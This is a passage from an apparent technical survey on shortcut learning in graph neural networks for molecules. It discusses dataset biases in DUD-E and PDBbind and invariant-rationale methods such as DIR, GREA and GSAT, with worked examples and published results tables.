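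Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, tested whether models trained on DUD-E use the protein at all. They used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which read the protein and ligand as a three-dimensional grid, not as a graph. CNNs trained on both the protein and the ligand reached an average AUC of 0.98. New CNNs trained with a single dummy atom in place of the protein also averaged 0.98, a difference of only 0.001 per target. Removing the protein from the input of CNNs that had been trained with it changed the AUC by an average of 0.0006.

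Binding depends on how the ligand and the protein fit together, so these CNNs cannot have learned what their designers intended. We can test for this by deleting the protein, which requires neither an explainer nor ground-truth rationales. If the prediction stays the same, a rationale that highlights contacts between the ligand and the protein is unfaithful, however plausible it looks.

The ligands alone contain two shortcuts. Molecules that bind to the same protein often resemble one another, which Chen, Cruz and colleagues call analogue bias. Decoys may also carry recognizable traces of how they were chosen, which is decoy bias. The actives and decoys were so easy to separate that CNNs trained on five of each did well on many targets. A method that labels a ligand by its most similar neighbors in the training set reached an AUC above 0.90 for 97 of the 102 targets.

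To separate the two biases, Chen, Cruz and colleagues took CNNs trained on the ligands of one target and tested them on the ligands of every other target. They did this once with the original decoys and once with new decoys, for which they used actives of other proteins. The new decoys cannot contain traces of the original selection procedure. The average AUCs were:

| Training and test targets | Original decoys | Actives as decoys |
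|---|---|---|
| Same protein | 0.983 | 0.927 |
| Proteins with a similar function | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| Proteins with different functions | 0.618 | 0.500 |

The last row isolates decoy bias. A CNN given neither the protein nor any ligands of a related protein should do no better than chance, and with the new decoys it didn't. With the original decoys it did better, sometimes by a large margin. For example, a CNN trained on ligands of HIV integrase, a viral enzyme, separated actives from decoys for COMT, an unrelated enzyme, with an AUC of 0.998.

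In the causal diagrams, decoy bias resembles the chloride salt, because the dataset's designers selected a molecule's structure to suit its label. Learning this pattern is useless outside DUD-E. Analogue bias is easier to defend, because similar molecules often bind to the same protein, and a model that learns this can help chemists find variants of a known drug. The model fails when chemists need a new kind of ligand or have a new target.

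### Do affinity models remember ligands?

PDBbind contains no decoys. It is a collection of protein–ligand complexes with known three-dimensional structures and measured binding affinities, and the task is to predict the affinity. A complex can be given to a GNN as one graph, with edges inside the protein, edges inside the ligand, and interaction edges between the two. A model that has learned how binding works should depend heavily on the interaction edges.

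Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2023), in *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities*, trained six GNNs on standard affinity data and examined which edges determined their predictions. Their main explainer, EdgeSHAPer, estimates an edge's contribution by adding it to many different sets of other edges. They used GNNExplainer as a check. For each prediction, they took the 25 highest-ranked edges and counted the edges of each kind. The table shows, in percent, the average share of ligand edges according to EdgeSHAPer and how the share of interaction edges changed from weakly to strongly binding complexes according to each explainer.

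| GNN | Ligand edges | Interaction edges, EdgeSHAPer | Interaction edges, GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 69.9 | 20.2 → 22.4 | 25.2 → 53.2 |
| GAT | 65.6 | 16.8 → 23.6 | 26.0 → 30.8 |
| GIN | 59.5 | 16.8 → 30.0 | 24.1 → 22.2 |
| GINE | 62.3 | 28.0 → 27.2 | 18.5 → 29.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 69.2 | 19.5 → 20.0 | 22.1 → 35.0 |
| GC-GNN | 44.8 | 33.7 → 51.6 | 40.8 → 58.2 |

In five of the six GNNs, ligand edges made up well over half of the top 25 edges. In a University of Bonn statement, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), Bajorath said that the models mainly remembered chemically similar molecules from training, regardless of the protein. He compared them to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to count but was reading people's faces. Mastropietro and colleagues drew a milder conclusion in the paper itself. They found a strong influence of ligand memorization, but also that some GNNs relied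 more on interactions when the affinity was high.

The figures support the milder conclusion for one model, GC-GNN, which both explainers show using more interaction edges for stronger binders. For GCN, only GNNExplainer shows a large increase, and for GIN, only EdgeSHAPer does. When two explainers disagree this much about the same GNN, at least one of them is misleading. GAT was also more accurate than GC-GNN while using far fewer interaction edges. Its average error in the supplementary data was 1.23, compared with 1.35 for GC-GNN.

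A high share of ligand edges does not prove memorization either. Heavier molecules tend to bind more strongly, and *PlayMolecule Glimpse* identifies this relationship as a possible shortcut for affinity models. A GNN that estimated affinity from ligand size would also highlight ligand edges, without memorizing specific molecules. Distinguishing the two explanations requires changing the training data.

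### Removing the overlap

Researchers usually train binding affinity models on PDBbind and test them on the CASF benchmark, whose 2016 version has 285 protein-ligand complexes. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared every training complex with every test complex by protein structure, ligand structure, ligand position and affinity. They found nearly 600 very similar pairs, which involved 49% of the CASF complexes.

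They then measured how much a model could gain from these pairs without learning any chemistry. A simple search algorithm predicted the affinity of each test complex by averaging the affinities of the five training complexes with the most similar ligands. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.707 with the measured values and a root-mean-square error of 1.539, which was competitive with some published neural networks. The error is on a logarithmic scale, where 1 corresponds to a factor of ten.

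Next, they removed the training complexes that resembled test complexes, about 4% of the total, and another 7.8% that were near-duplicates of other training complexes. They call the result PDBbind CleanSplit. They retrained only two published models, because most others lacked usable code or data. The error of Pafnucy, a CNN from 2018, rose from 1.046 to 1.484. The error of GenScore, a more recent graph-based model, rose much less, to 1.362. The ligand search's error rose to 1.711.

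CleanSplit penalizes memorization slightly more than a neutral split would. The filter removes a training complex with the same ligand as a test complex only if their affinities are similar. Complexes with different affinities stay, and a model that memorizes a ligand's affinity from them will predict the wrong value for the test complex. Part of the increase in error may come from these cases. The result for Pafnucy is still striking because so few complexes were removed.

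Graber and colleagues also built a new GNN, GEMS, which adds features from language models trained on proteins and molecules. Trained on CleanSplit, GEMS had an error of 1.308, the lowest of the three. Their best evidence that cleaner data improve generalization comes from the 144 CASF complexes that already had no close match in PDBbind. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.483 after training on all of PDBbind and 1.367 after training on the smaller CleanSplit. GEMS did poorly on CleanSplit at first, and they changed its design considerably before it reached these results. If CASF scores guided the changes, the benchmark was no longer a fully independent test.

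The evidence about what GEMS uses is weaker. When Graber and colleagues removed the protein, the model's error on CASF rose by 0.26 to 1.572 with training on CleanSplit, and by 0.20 to 1.424 with training on the full PDBbind. They conclude that GEMS, trained on CleanSplit, bases its predictions on a genuine understanding of protein–ligand interactions. But the difference between the two increases is not large, and the test shows only that the protein matters in some way. CleanSplit can still contain a test protein with a different ligand, so a model could learn that certain proteins tend to bind strongly without using how the two molecules fit together.

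*A Small Step Toward Generalizability* points out that a loss of accuracy without the protein proves only that the model uses some information about it, and that we have to observe which inputs matter. The disagreement between EdgeSHAPer and GNNExplainer shows how hard this is. Other work has focused on the data. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) had already separated similar proteins and ligands and built a new test set from complexes deposited since 2020. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that the common benchmarks still do not reflect how hard it is to predict binding for new protein targets.

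Controlled alterations are also harder to interpret for real affinities. McCloskey and colleagues knew that an altered molecule still obeyed their rule, and Wang and Shen knew that a false motif was false, so they could count a changed or unchanged prediction as an error. Suppose instead that a GNN predicts strong binding because of a charged nitrogen, and the predicted affinity drops sharply when we remove it. This shows that the GNN depends on the nitrogen, but the real binding may depend on it too. To check the prediction for the altered molecule, somebody has to make the molecule and measure how strongly it binds.

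## DIR: swapping backgrounds to find the invariant rationale

Graber and colleagues could remove the overlap from PDBbind because they knew what to look for. When nobody knows the shortcut, the alternative is to change how the model learns. Wu and colleagues did this with DIR (Discovering Invariant Rationales), presented at ICLR 2022. DIR pairs the rationale of one graph with the backgrounds of other graphs and penalizes the model if its error depends on the background. The idea builds on earlier work with text.

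### A predictor that knows the environment

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses beer reviews as its example. Each review describes and scores several aspects of a beer, and a model has to predict the smell score from a short passage. The right rationale is the sentence about smell. But a beer that smells good often tastes good too, so the sentence about taste and the overall verdict also predict the score. An extractor trained only for accuracy may select any of them.

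A small calculation shows how environments can separate these cases. As in the numerical example for invariant risk minimization (IRM), let $X_1$ be a cause of the label $Y$ and $X_2$ an effect. Here, though, each of the three variables is 0 or 1 with equal probability. $Y$ agrees with $X_1$ 90% of the time, and $X_2$ agrees with $Y$ 90% of the time, so either variable predicts the label with 90% accuracy. Suppose that in a second environment $X_1$ equals 1 in 60% of cases and nothing else changes. The probability that $Y = 1$ when $X_1 = 1$ is still 0.9, but the probability that $Y = 1$ when $X_2 = 1$ rises to about 0.926. Knowing the environment therefore improves a prediction from $X_2$ but not one from $X_1$.

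Chang and colleagues built a training method, InvRat, on this difference. An extractor selects a rationale, and two predictors try to infer the label from it. One of them sees only the rationale, and the other also knows which environment the example came from. If $L_i$ is the average loss of the predictor without that knowledge and $L_e$ the loss of the one with it, the extractor minimizes

$$L_i + \lambda\, h(L_i - L_e)$$

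where $h$ is an increasing function and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A large gap means that the relation between rationale and label differs between environments.

InvRat was tested on movie reviews with an added comma or full stop. The punctuation mark matched the review's sentiment with probability 0.9 in one training environment and 0.7 in the other, but 0.1 or 0.3 in the test data. An extractor trained for accuracy alone included the mark in 78.24% of its rationales, and the model classified 72.25% of the test reviews correctly. InvRat never included the mark and classified 87.05% correctly.

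On beer reviews, the methods differed more in their rationales than in their accuracy. When they selected 20-word passages about appearance, 58% of what InvRat selected matched the text that people had marked as relevant, compared with 14% and 16% for two other methods. The method that scored 16% was slightly more accurate than InvRat on the validation data (82.6% versus 81.3%).

Like IRM, InvRat needs an environment label for every training example. Chang and colleagues created their own environments for the movie reviews and grouped the beer reviews by how strongly the scores were correlated. Wu and colleagues instead looked for a way to generate environments from the graphs.

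### One training step of DIR

Consider a house on a tree from Spurious-Motif. DIR's extractor is a GNN that computes a vector $z_i$ for every node and gives the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ the score

$$M_{ij} = \sigma(z_i^\top z_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. DIR keeps a fixed share $r$ of the edges, those with the highest scores, as the rationale. The other edges form the remainder. If the extractor works well, the rationale contains the house and the remainder contains most of the tree.

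Wu and colleagues set $r$ to 0.25 for Spurious-Motif, which keeps about 9 of the 35 edges in an average training graph. A house has six edges, so even a perfect ranking would leave some of the tree in the rationale. In an average test graph, with 131 edges, the rationale has about 33 edges, at least 27 of which belong to the base.

DIR collects the remainders of many training graphs in a memory bank. For a swap, it draws one of them, such as a wheel, and pairs it with the house. It does not attach the wheel to the house to make a new graph. A second GNN encodes the two pieces separately, and two classifiers turn the results into scores for each label, $\hat{y}_c$ for the rationale and $\hat{y}_s$ for the remainder. The joint prediction multiplies them label by label:

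$$\hat{y} = \hat{y}_c \odot \sigma(\hat{y}_s)$$

Suppose the rationale gives the label "house" a score of 2. The classifier for remainders has learned that trees usually come with houses, so its factor for "house" is 0.9 for a tree and 0.1 for a wheel. The joint score is then 1.8 with the tree and 0.2 with the wheel. When DIR swaps the tree for the wheel, it still counts "house" as the correct answer, so the loss rises. Training can lower the loss by raising the rationale's own score for "house".

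A separate loss trains the classifier for remainders, called the shortcut classifier, to predict each graph's label from that graph's own remainder. This loss updates only the shortcut classifier's weights, so it does not interfere with what the extractor and encoder learn. After training, DIR no longer needs the bank or the shortcut classifier. It predicts from $\hat{y}_c$ alone and shows the rationale as its explanation.

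### Mean and variance over the swaps

Let $R_s$ be the average loss over the training graphs when DIR pairs all of them with the same remainder $s$. The extractor, the encoder and the rationale classifier minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_s[R_s] + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_s(R_s)$$

which is the mean risk over all swaps plus $\lambda$ times its variance. Here is an example with two graphs and invented losses:

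| | With the tree | With the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| House, originally on the tree | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Crane, originally on the wheel | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average ($R_s$) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The extractor in the table has a mean risk of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01. A second extractor, with a risk of 0.525 for either background, has zero variance. Without the variance term, training would select the extractor in the table because its mean risk is lower. With $\lambda = 10$, training would select the second extractor because its total is 0.525, compared with 0.6 for the extractor in the table.

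For Spurious-Motif, Wu and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.01$. With that value, the penalty in the example would be only 0.0001 and would not affect the choice, so the losses must vary much more in real training for the penalty to matter. The best value depends strongly on the dataset (they used 100 for Graph-SST2, a dataset of sentences). Accuracy drops sharply if $\lambda$ is too large, because training then favors equal losses over low ones.

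The variance term can also miss dependence on the background. If the crane's losses were 0.8 and 0.2, both backgrounds would average 0.5 and the variance would be zero, although each graph's loss would still depend heavily on its background. Such cancellation is likely in Spurious-Motif, where each base favors one label at the expense of the others and the three labels are equally common. The mean term still includes the high losses after an unfavorable swap.

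### When the theorem holds

Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only the rule that predicts the label from the causal subgraph $C$ minimizes both the mean risk and the variance.

One condition is independence. Once we know $C$, the spurious part $S$ must contain no further information about the label, in any environment:

$$Y \perp S \mid C$$

This is true of FIIF shortcuts, such as the carbon chain, but not of PIIF shortcuts, such as the chloride ion. The background must also not influence the cause. If it did, replacing the background could also change $C$, and even the correct rule could have different losses on different backgrounds.

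The other main condition, uniqueness, is that only one subgraph qualifies as $C$ and no part of the background can take its place. A molecule with two nitro groups violates this condition if either group alone would be enough to determine the label. Wu and colleagues accept that several candidates can exist in practice, and say the smallest should then be the rationale. Finding the smallest takes too much computation, so they fix the size of the rationale with $r$.

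The proof takes the true $C$ as given and replaces the true $S$. Both are unknown during training, so DIR swaps whatever its extractor did not select. The theorem therefore supports the objective if the split is correct, but does not show that training will find the correct split.

### How large the gains are

The table compares DIR with ordinary training, IRM, and a version of DIR without the variance term ($\lambda = 0$). All figures are percentages and measure accuracy, except for Molhiv, where they measure AUC.

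| Dataset | Ordinary training | IRM | DIR without variance | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious-Motif, balanced | 42.99 | 42.26 | 45.87 | 47.03 |
| Spurious-Motif, $b = 0.5$ | 39.69 | 41.30 | 43.81 | 45.50 |
| Spurious-Motif, $b = 0.7$ | 38.93 | 40.16 | 42.69 | 43.36 |
| Spurious-Motif, $b = 0.9$ | 33.61 | 35.12 | 37.12 | 39.87 |
| MNIST-75sp | 12.71 | 18.62 | 17.74 | 20.36 |
| Graph-SST2 | 81.44 | 81.01 | 81.74 | 83.29 |
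| Molhiv | 76.20 | 74.46 | 76.05 | 77.05 |

At $b = 0.9$, DIR reaches 39.87% accuracy, compared with 33.61% for ordinary training and 33.3% for guessing. The gain of about six points over ordinary training is larger than the variation between runs, but DIR still misclassifies three graphs in five. DIR also beats ordinary training by four points in the balanced version, where the base does not predict the label, so much of its advantage at $b = 0.9$ may not come from avoiding the shortcut. Swapping backgrounds could help because it gives the model more varied training examples. Wu and colleagues give the same explanation for the results they get without the variance term.

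Without that term, DIR still beats ordinary training in all four versions of Spurious-Motif and keeps more than half of the full method's advantage. The variance term has a small weight but adds another 1.57 points on average. It helps most at $b = 0.9$, where the bias is strongest, adding 2.75 points.

The comparison with IRM is weak evidence about the two principles, because Wu and colleagues had no environment labels and divided the training data into random groups for IRM. The correlation between base and motif is roughly the same in each random group, so IRM has no difference to detect.

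DIR's rationales are also only slightly better than those of competing methods. At $b = 0.9$, its Precision@5 is 0.192, compared with 0.134 for attention. On average, fewer than one of the five highest-ranked edges belongs to the motif, so a person looking at these edges would mostly see the base.

How to interpret the results on the other datasets depends on the kind of shift and the size of the rationale. MNIST-75sp turns images of handwritten digits into graphs of up to 75 patches, and its test graphs have random noise added to their node features. DIR's accuracy of 20.36% is well above the 12.71% of ordinary training, but guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, and a GNN with extra structural features scored 19.03%. With $r = 0.8$, the rationale also contains four fifths of the edges, so the result is weak evidence that finding a small causal subgraph helps.

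DIR gains almost two points on Graph-SST2, a dataset of sentences labeled by sentiment, with words as nodes. However, the shortcut classifier, which receives only the part that DIR rejected, reaches 81.14%, almost the same as ordinary training on whole sentences. The rejected part must therefore contain plenty of information about the label, although the rationale is supposed to hold the cause. The test sentences also average only 3.45 nodes, so there is little to divide between the rationale and the rest.

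Molhiv consists of molecules labeled by whether they inhibit HIV replication. DIR scores 0.85 points higher than ordinary training on it, but the reported margins are 0.57 for DIR and 1.14 for ordinary training, so the difference could be due to chance.

### GREA and the return to real molecules

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations*, modified the swap and tested it on seven molecule datasets and four polymer datasets. Their method, GREA, scores nodes instead of edges. Each node $v$ gets a value $m_v$ between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that it belongs to the rationale. A GNN computes the node vectors $h_v$ on the complete graph, and GREA divides them between the rationale and the environment, its name for the remainder:

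$$h^{(r)} = \sum_v m_v h_v, \qquad h^{(e)} = \sum_v (1 - m_v) h_v$$

GREA swaps environments by adding the rationale vector of graph $i$ to the environment vector of graph $j$ and training the classifier to predict the label of graph $i$ from the sum. It also trains the classifier on the rationale vector alone, which it uses for the final prediction. Another term keeps the average of $m_v$ near a chosen value. GREA has no variance term and no shortcut classifier.

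Liu, Zhao and colleagues ran DIR on the same data and tried both methods with and without GREA's replacement step. The table gives results for four of their eleven datasets, all with the same type of GNN. The scores are $R^2$ for the polymer properties, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and AUC for Tox21 and HIV, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Oxygen permeability | Melting temperature | Tox21 | HIV |
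|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 0.871 | 0.677 | 0.765 | 0.770 |
| DIR | 0.135 | 0.380 | 0.473 | 0.747 |
| DIR with GREA's replacement | 0.915 | 0.520 | 0.744 | 0.749 |
| GREA without replacement | 0.459 | 0.679 | 0.781 | 0.738 |
| GREA | 0.941 | 0.716 | 0.782 | 0.779 |

DIR does badly here, and on Tox21 it falls below chance. Liu, Zhao and colleagues argue that DIR cannot find good rationales in small datasets, and that it loses an atom's context when it encodes a subgraph in isolation. The oxygen dataset, with 595 polymers, is the smallest and fits this explanation. But a score below chance can also mean that training failed or that the settings did not suit the data. On HIV, which Wu and colleagues call Molhiv, DIR scored lower than IRM, the reverse of their result.

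The replacement step clearly helps on the oxygen data but hardly changes GREA's result on Tox21. Liu, Zhao and colleagues split the polymers at random, so the gain comes from more varied examples, not from better generalization to a new environment. The tables also include no results for a GNN with ordinary training, so we cannot tell from them whether GREA improves on ordinary training.

GREA computes the node vectors before it divides the graph, which preserves each atom's context. This weakens the explanation, because the vector of an atom in the rationale already contains information about its neighbors in the environment. Swapping environments replaces the environment's vectors but does not remove this information from the rationale's vectors.

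### If the first split is wrong

DIR and GREA rely on the extractor putting most of the cause in the rationale from early on. If it selects the tree instead of the house, the remainders contain houses, cycles and cranes, and DIR pairs the tree with each of them while the label stays "house". The model then learns to predict "house" from the tree whatever the motif, which is the shortcut DIR was meant to remove. In 2023, Chen and colleagues proved that swapping can do harm in this situation.

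The danger is greatest at high bias, where the base is the clue the model is most likely to pick up early in training. When Wu and colleagues tracked DIR's training on Spurious-Motif, the variance first rose and then fell almost to zero. Precision improved quickly while the variance rose and slowly afterwards, and the rationales halfway through training already looked much like the final ones. They consider it sensible that the model first chooses rationales and then learns to classify them, but this also means that an early mistake is likely to last, because DIR has little time to correct it.

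Their results suggest that such mistakes happen. At $b = 0.9$, the Precision@5 of DIR varies by 0.044 between runs, about three times as much as in the other versions, as one would expect if some runs settle on a worse split than others. The shortcut classifier's low score on the test graphs, 33.43%, doesn't rule out a motif in the remainder. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the whole graph, motif included, scores hardly more, so the shortcut classifier could have learned the base and ignored a motif that was there.

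Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, found that training can start badly even on unbiased data, because an extractor and a predictor trained together can create a spurious correlation that the data do not contain. For example, an extractor might happen to select a comma from positive reviews and a full stop from negative ones. Both marks are equally common in the original reviews, but in the selected text the mark predicts the label perfectly, so the predictor learns to use it and training then reinforces the extractor's choice. To prevent this, they attack the predictor to find such correlations, then train it not to use them. They tested this method on six text datasets and two graph datasets.

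The case for DIR is that the split only has to be good enough for the swaps to improve it. If the rationale contains most of the house and a few edges of the tree, replacing the rest weakens the link between trees and houses, and the house becomes the more reliable clue. DIR's higher precision in every version of Spurious-Motif is consistent with this. The improvement is limited because the bank contains only backgrounds from the training data. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that DIR may fail on a background it has never seen, such as a star-shaped base, and suggest using prior knowledge to add other possible backgrounds.

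### If the swap changes the label

The swap also assumes that the label depends only on the rationale. This is true in Spurious-Motif, where a house on a wheel is still labeled "house", but it can fail for molecules. Under one of McCloskey and colleagues' artificial rules, a molecule binds if it contains a fluoride, an unbranched alkane, and either a primary amine or no alcohol. A molecule with a fluoride and an unbranched alkane but neither a primary amine nor an alcohol therefore binds. If we replace the rest of the molecule with a piece that contains an alcohol but no primary amine, it no longer binds, but DIR would still train on the label "binds". No small subgraph could serve as the rationale here, because the label depends partly on the absence of an alcohol.

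Yu, Liang and He (2023), in *Mind the Label Shift of Augmentation-based Graph OOD Generalization*, go further and argue that editing a graph's structure inevitably changes its label. Spurious-Motif is a counterexample to this general claim. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Distribution and Label Consistency for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, make the more careful point that a small change to a molecule can greatly alter its properties, so the new graph may be unrealistic or have a different label. Their method learns to generate new graphs that resemble existing graphs with the same label. This makes a wrong label less likely, but the method still assigns the original label without checking that it is correct for the new graph.

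DIR and GREA still have this problem, even though they combine scores or vectors and never build a new molecule, because the loss requires the original label after every swap. If the effect of a functional group depends on the rest of the molecule, training pushes the model to ignore that dependence. A chemist cannot check the label either, because the swapped pair does not correspond to a definite molecule. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Effective Graph Rationalization via Boosting Environment Diversity* that combining representations also gives too little variety. Their method, GRBE, mixes the environments of several graphs and joins them to a rationale as actual graphs. One could inspect these graphs, but their labels rest on the same assumption that a swap leaves the label unchanged.

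Training on harmless swaps can also have drawbacks, as an experiment on a different task suggests. In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) trained networks to find a graph's minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all its nodes. Attaching a new subgraph by a single edge provably doesn't change which of the original edges are in the tree, but attaching it by two edges can remove one. Dong and Qin trained a graph transformer, a network in which all parts of the graph can exchange information directly, to keep its predictions unchanged after single-edge attachments.

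On small graphs, this training reduced the share of wrongly changed predictions from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the training method. Accuracy on unaltered graphs stayed the same. But when a two-edge attachment forced an original edge out of the tree, the network changed its prediction for that edge in only 66.0% to 79.0% of cases, compared with 97.6% before. It still responded to about 99.5% of the changes that Dong and Qin made inside the original graph, so testing only those changes would not have revealed the loss. The task does not require this loss, because when they ran the ordinarily trained network separately on each part of the graph that stays connected after the removal of any one node, the wrongly changed predictions disappeared and the correct responses remained.

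None of the attachments in training changed the answer, so the network could satisfy the objective by becoming less sensitive to attached material in general. DIR's training has the same gap, since no swap comes with a new label. This is only an analogy, because Dong and Qin did not test DIR or any other method that produces rationales. Their two-edge attachments also differed from the single-edge ones in edge weights and selection method, so the exact cause of the loss is uncertain.

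A similar test of DIR would need swaps known to change the label, which we could make using the artificial binding rules. We could train DIR on the rule about alcohols, add an alcohol to a binding molecule that has no amine, and see whether the prediction changes. DIR predicts from the rationale alone, so the prediction can change only if the extractor includes the alcohol in the rationale or selects a different rationale because of it.

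## GSAT: limiting the information a rationale can carry

DIR's swaps can leave a graph with the wrong label. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022), from the same year as DIR, introduced GSAT (Graph Stochastic Attention), which needs no swaps. GSAT removes edges at random during training. The model can protect an edge from removal, but doing so adds a penalty to the loss. The edges it protects despite the penalty form the rationale.

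### The information bottleneck

GSAT is based on the information bottleneck, a principle for finding the part of an input that predicts the label while revealing as little as possible about the rest of the input. Mutual information, $I(A;B)$, measures in bits how much knowing $A$ reduces our uncertainty about $B$. If half of all compounds are mutagenic and the nitro group determines which ones, then knowing whether the group is present gives 1 bit of information about the label. For a graph $G$ with label $Y$, the bottleneck looks for the subgraph $G_S$ that maximizes

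$$I(G_S; Y) - \beta\, I(G_S; G)$$

where $\beta$ sets the cost of information about the graph.

Take the supplier whose nitro compounds usually have a long carbon chain. Suppose that half of the compounds contain the nitro group, that the group determines the label without error, and that the chain matches the group in 90% of cases. If we treat each part as simply present or absent, the values in bits are:

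| Rationale | Information about the label | Information about the graph |
|---|---|---|
| nitro group | 1 | 1 |
| carbon chain | 0.53 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1.47 |

For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the nitro group alone has the highest score, because adding the chain would increase the information about the graph but not about the label. The calculation needs only one dataset and no environment labels, whereas IRM can fail on a FIIF shortcut like this one even with them.

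Miao and colleagues prefer limiting a rationale's information to limiting its size because relevant subgraphs vary so much. A group that makes a molecule insoluble can be a single chlorine atom or have ten carbon atoms, and a molecule can contain several such groups in different places. DIR selects a fixed share of edges, so it cannot adapt to this variation.

### The penalty for one edge

GSAT's extractor computes a vector for every node. For each edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, it passes their two vectors through a small network, which outputs a probability $p_{uv}$. In each training step, GSAT keeps the edge with this probability, independently of the other edges, and the classifier predicts the label from the resulting graph. A yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, so GSAT uses a smooth approximation, Gumbel-softmax, which gives each edge a random weight between 0 and 1. To explain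 a prediction, GSAT ranks the edges by $p_{uv}$.

Mutual information is hard to compute for graphs, so Miao and colleagues derive a bound and minimize that instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(Y \mid G_S)\big] + \beta \sum_{(u,v) \in E} d(p_{uv})$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, averaged over the random subgraphs. The second adds a penalty $d$ for every edge whose probability $p$ departs from a base rate $r$:

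$$d(p) = p \log \frac{p}{r} + (1 - p) \log \frac{1 - p}{1 - r}$$ They set $\beta$ to one divided by the number of edges, which turns the sum into an average, and $r$ to 0.7 for most datasets. An edge with $p = 0.9$ then has a penalty of

$$0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.226 - 0.110 = 0.116$$

before we divide by the number of edges. Other probabilities give:

| Probability of keeping the edge | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
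|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 1.204 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.357 |

GSAT's penalty for removing an edge for certain is over three times its penalty for keeping it for certain. Edges that do not help the prediction therefore drift towards a probability of 0.7 rather than 0. This adds noise to the background, but the classifier still receives most of its edges. A wheel that has lost 30% of its edges, for example, may still be recognizable. The penalty is zero when every edge has a probability of 0.7, although such a random subgraph reveals a lot about the original graph.

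*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* analyses the ideal case in which the model makes no errors and every edge has a probability of either $r$ or 1. Each edge in the rationale then adds the same amount to the penalty, so the loss is lowest for the smallest subgraph that preserves the label. In this case GSAT does limit the rationale's size, although that size can differ from graph to graph.

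On Spurious-Motif, the penalty is too small to prevent a GNN that has not yet learned the motifs from relying on the base. In an average training graph of 35 edges, keeping the six edges of a house with certainty adds about 0.06 to the loss, and keeping the other 29 adds about 0.30. At $b = 0.9$, knowing the base lowers the classification loss by 0.71, from 1.10 to 0.39. Once the GNN recognizes the house, the base no longer improves the prediction, and the penalty pushes the probabilities of the base's edges back to 0.7. Like DIR, GSAT therefore depends on the GNN learning the motif at some point in training. Miao and colleagues start with $r = 0.9$ and lower it by 0.1 every ten epochs, so the classifier sees nearly complete graphs early on.

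### The theorem and the chloride ion

Miao and colleagues prove that the bottleneck selects the causal subgraph $C$ under this condition:

$$Y = f(C) + \varepsilon$$

Here $f$ is an invertible function and $\varepsilon$ is noise that is independent of the whole graph $G$. The theorem states that $C$ then maximizes the bottleneck objective for every $\beta$ from 0 to 1. The proof rewrites the problem as minimizing

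$$(1-\beta)\, I(G; Y \mid G_S) + \beta\, I(G; G_S \mid Y)$$

The first part measures how much information the graph adds about the label once we know the rationale, and the second measures how much information the rationale gives about the graph once we know the label. Neither can be negative, and according to the proof both are zero when $G_S = C$.

Now consider the chloride ion, which marks the compounds that tested positive, including the false positives. The noise $\varepsilon$ is the test error, so the graph contains information about $\varepsilon$, which violates the condition. Suppose that half of the compounds contain a nitro group, that the test is wrong in 10% of cases, and that the ion matches the test result in 95%:

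| Rationale | Information about the label | Information about the graph |
|---|---|---|
| nitro group | 0.53 | 1 |
| chloride ion | 0.71 | 1 |
| both | 0.83 | 1.58 |

The nitro group alone is never the best rationale. Under the objective, it is best to keep both parts when $\beta$ is below about 0.2, the ion alone when $\beta$ is between about 0.2 and 0.71, and neither when $\beta$ is higher. Limiting information cannot remove this PIIF shortcut, because the ion is more informative than the nitro group and incurs the same penalty.

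The example also shows a gap in the proof. Without the ion, the noise is independent of the graph, as the theorem requires, but the nitro group scores $0.53 - \beta$, which is worse than an empty rationale when $\beta$ exceeds 0.53. The proof does not account for the label and the graph together revealing the noise, since a positive result for a compound without a nitro group must be an error. The guarantee holds when the labels have no noise. GSAT uses a much smaller $\beta$, so this gap matters less in practice than the chloride ion.

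Invertibility is also a demanding condition, because it requires the label to determine which causal subgraph is present. In MUTAG, both NO₂ and NH₂ count as causes of mutagenicity, so we cannot tell from the label "mutagenic" which of them a molecule contains.

### GSAT's results

Spurious-Motif meets the theorem's condition, since the base depends on the motif and the labels have no noise. Miao and colleagues tested GSAT on it with two kinds of GNN, the graph isomorphism network (GIN) and PNA, which combines several summaries of a node's neighbours, such as their mean, maximum and sum. The table gives accuracy followed by explanation AUC, both in percent. The explanation AUC is the probability that an edge in the motif ranks above an edge outside it.

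| Model | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 0.7$ | $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, ordinary training | 39.87 | 39.04 | 38.57 |
| DIR | 45.49 / 78.15 | 41.13 / 77.68 | 37.61 / 49.08 |
| GSAT with GIN | 52.74 / 78.45 | 49.12 / 74.07 | 44.22 / 71.97 |
| GSAT with pre-trained GIN | 46.62 / 85.55 | 41.26 / 85.56 | 39.74 / 83.59 |
| PNA, ordinary training | 68.15 | 66.35 | 61.40 |
| GSAT with PNA | 68.74 / 83.34 | 64.38 / 86.94 | 57.01 / 88.66 |

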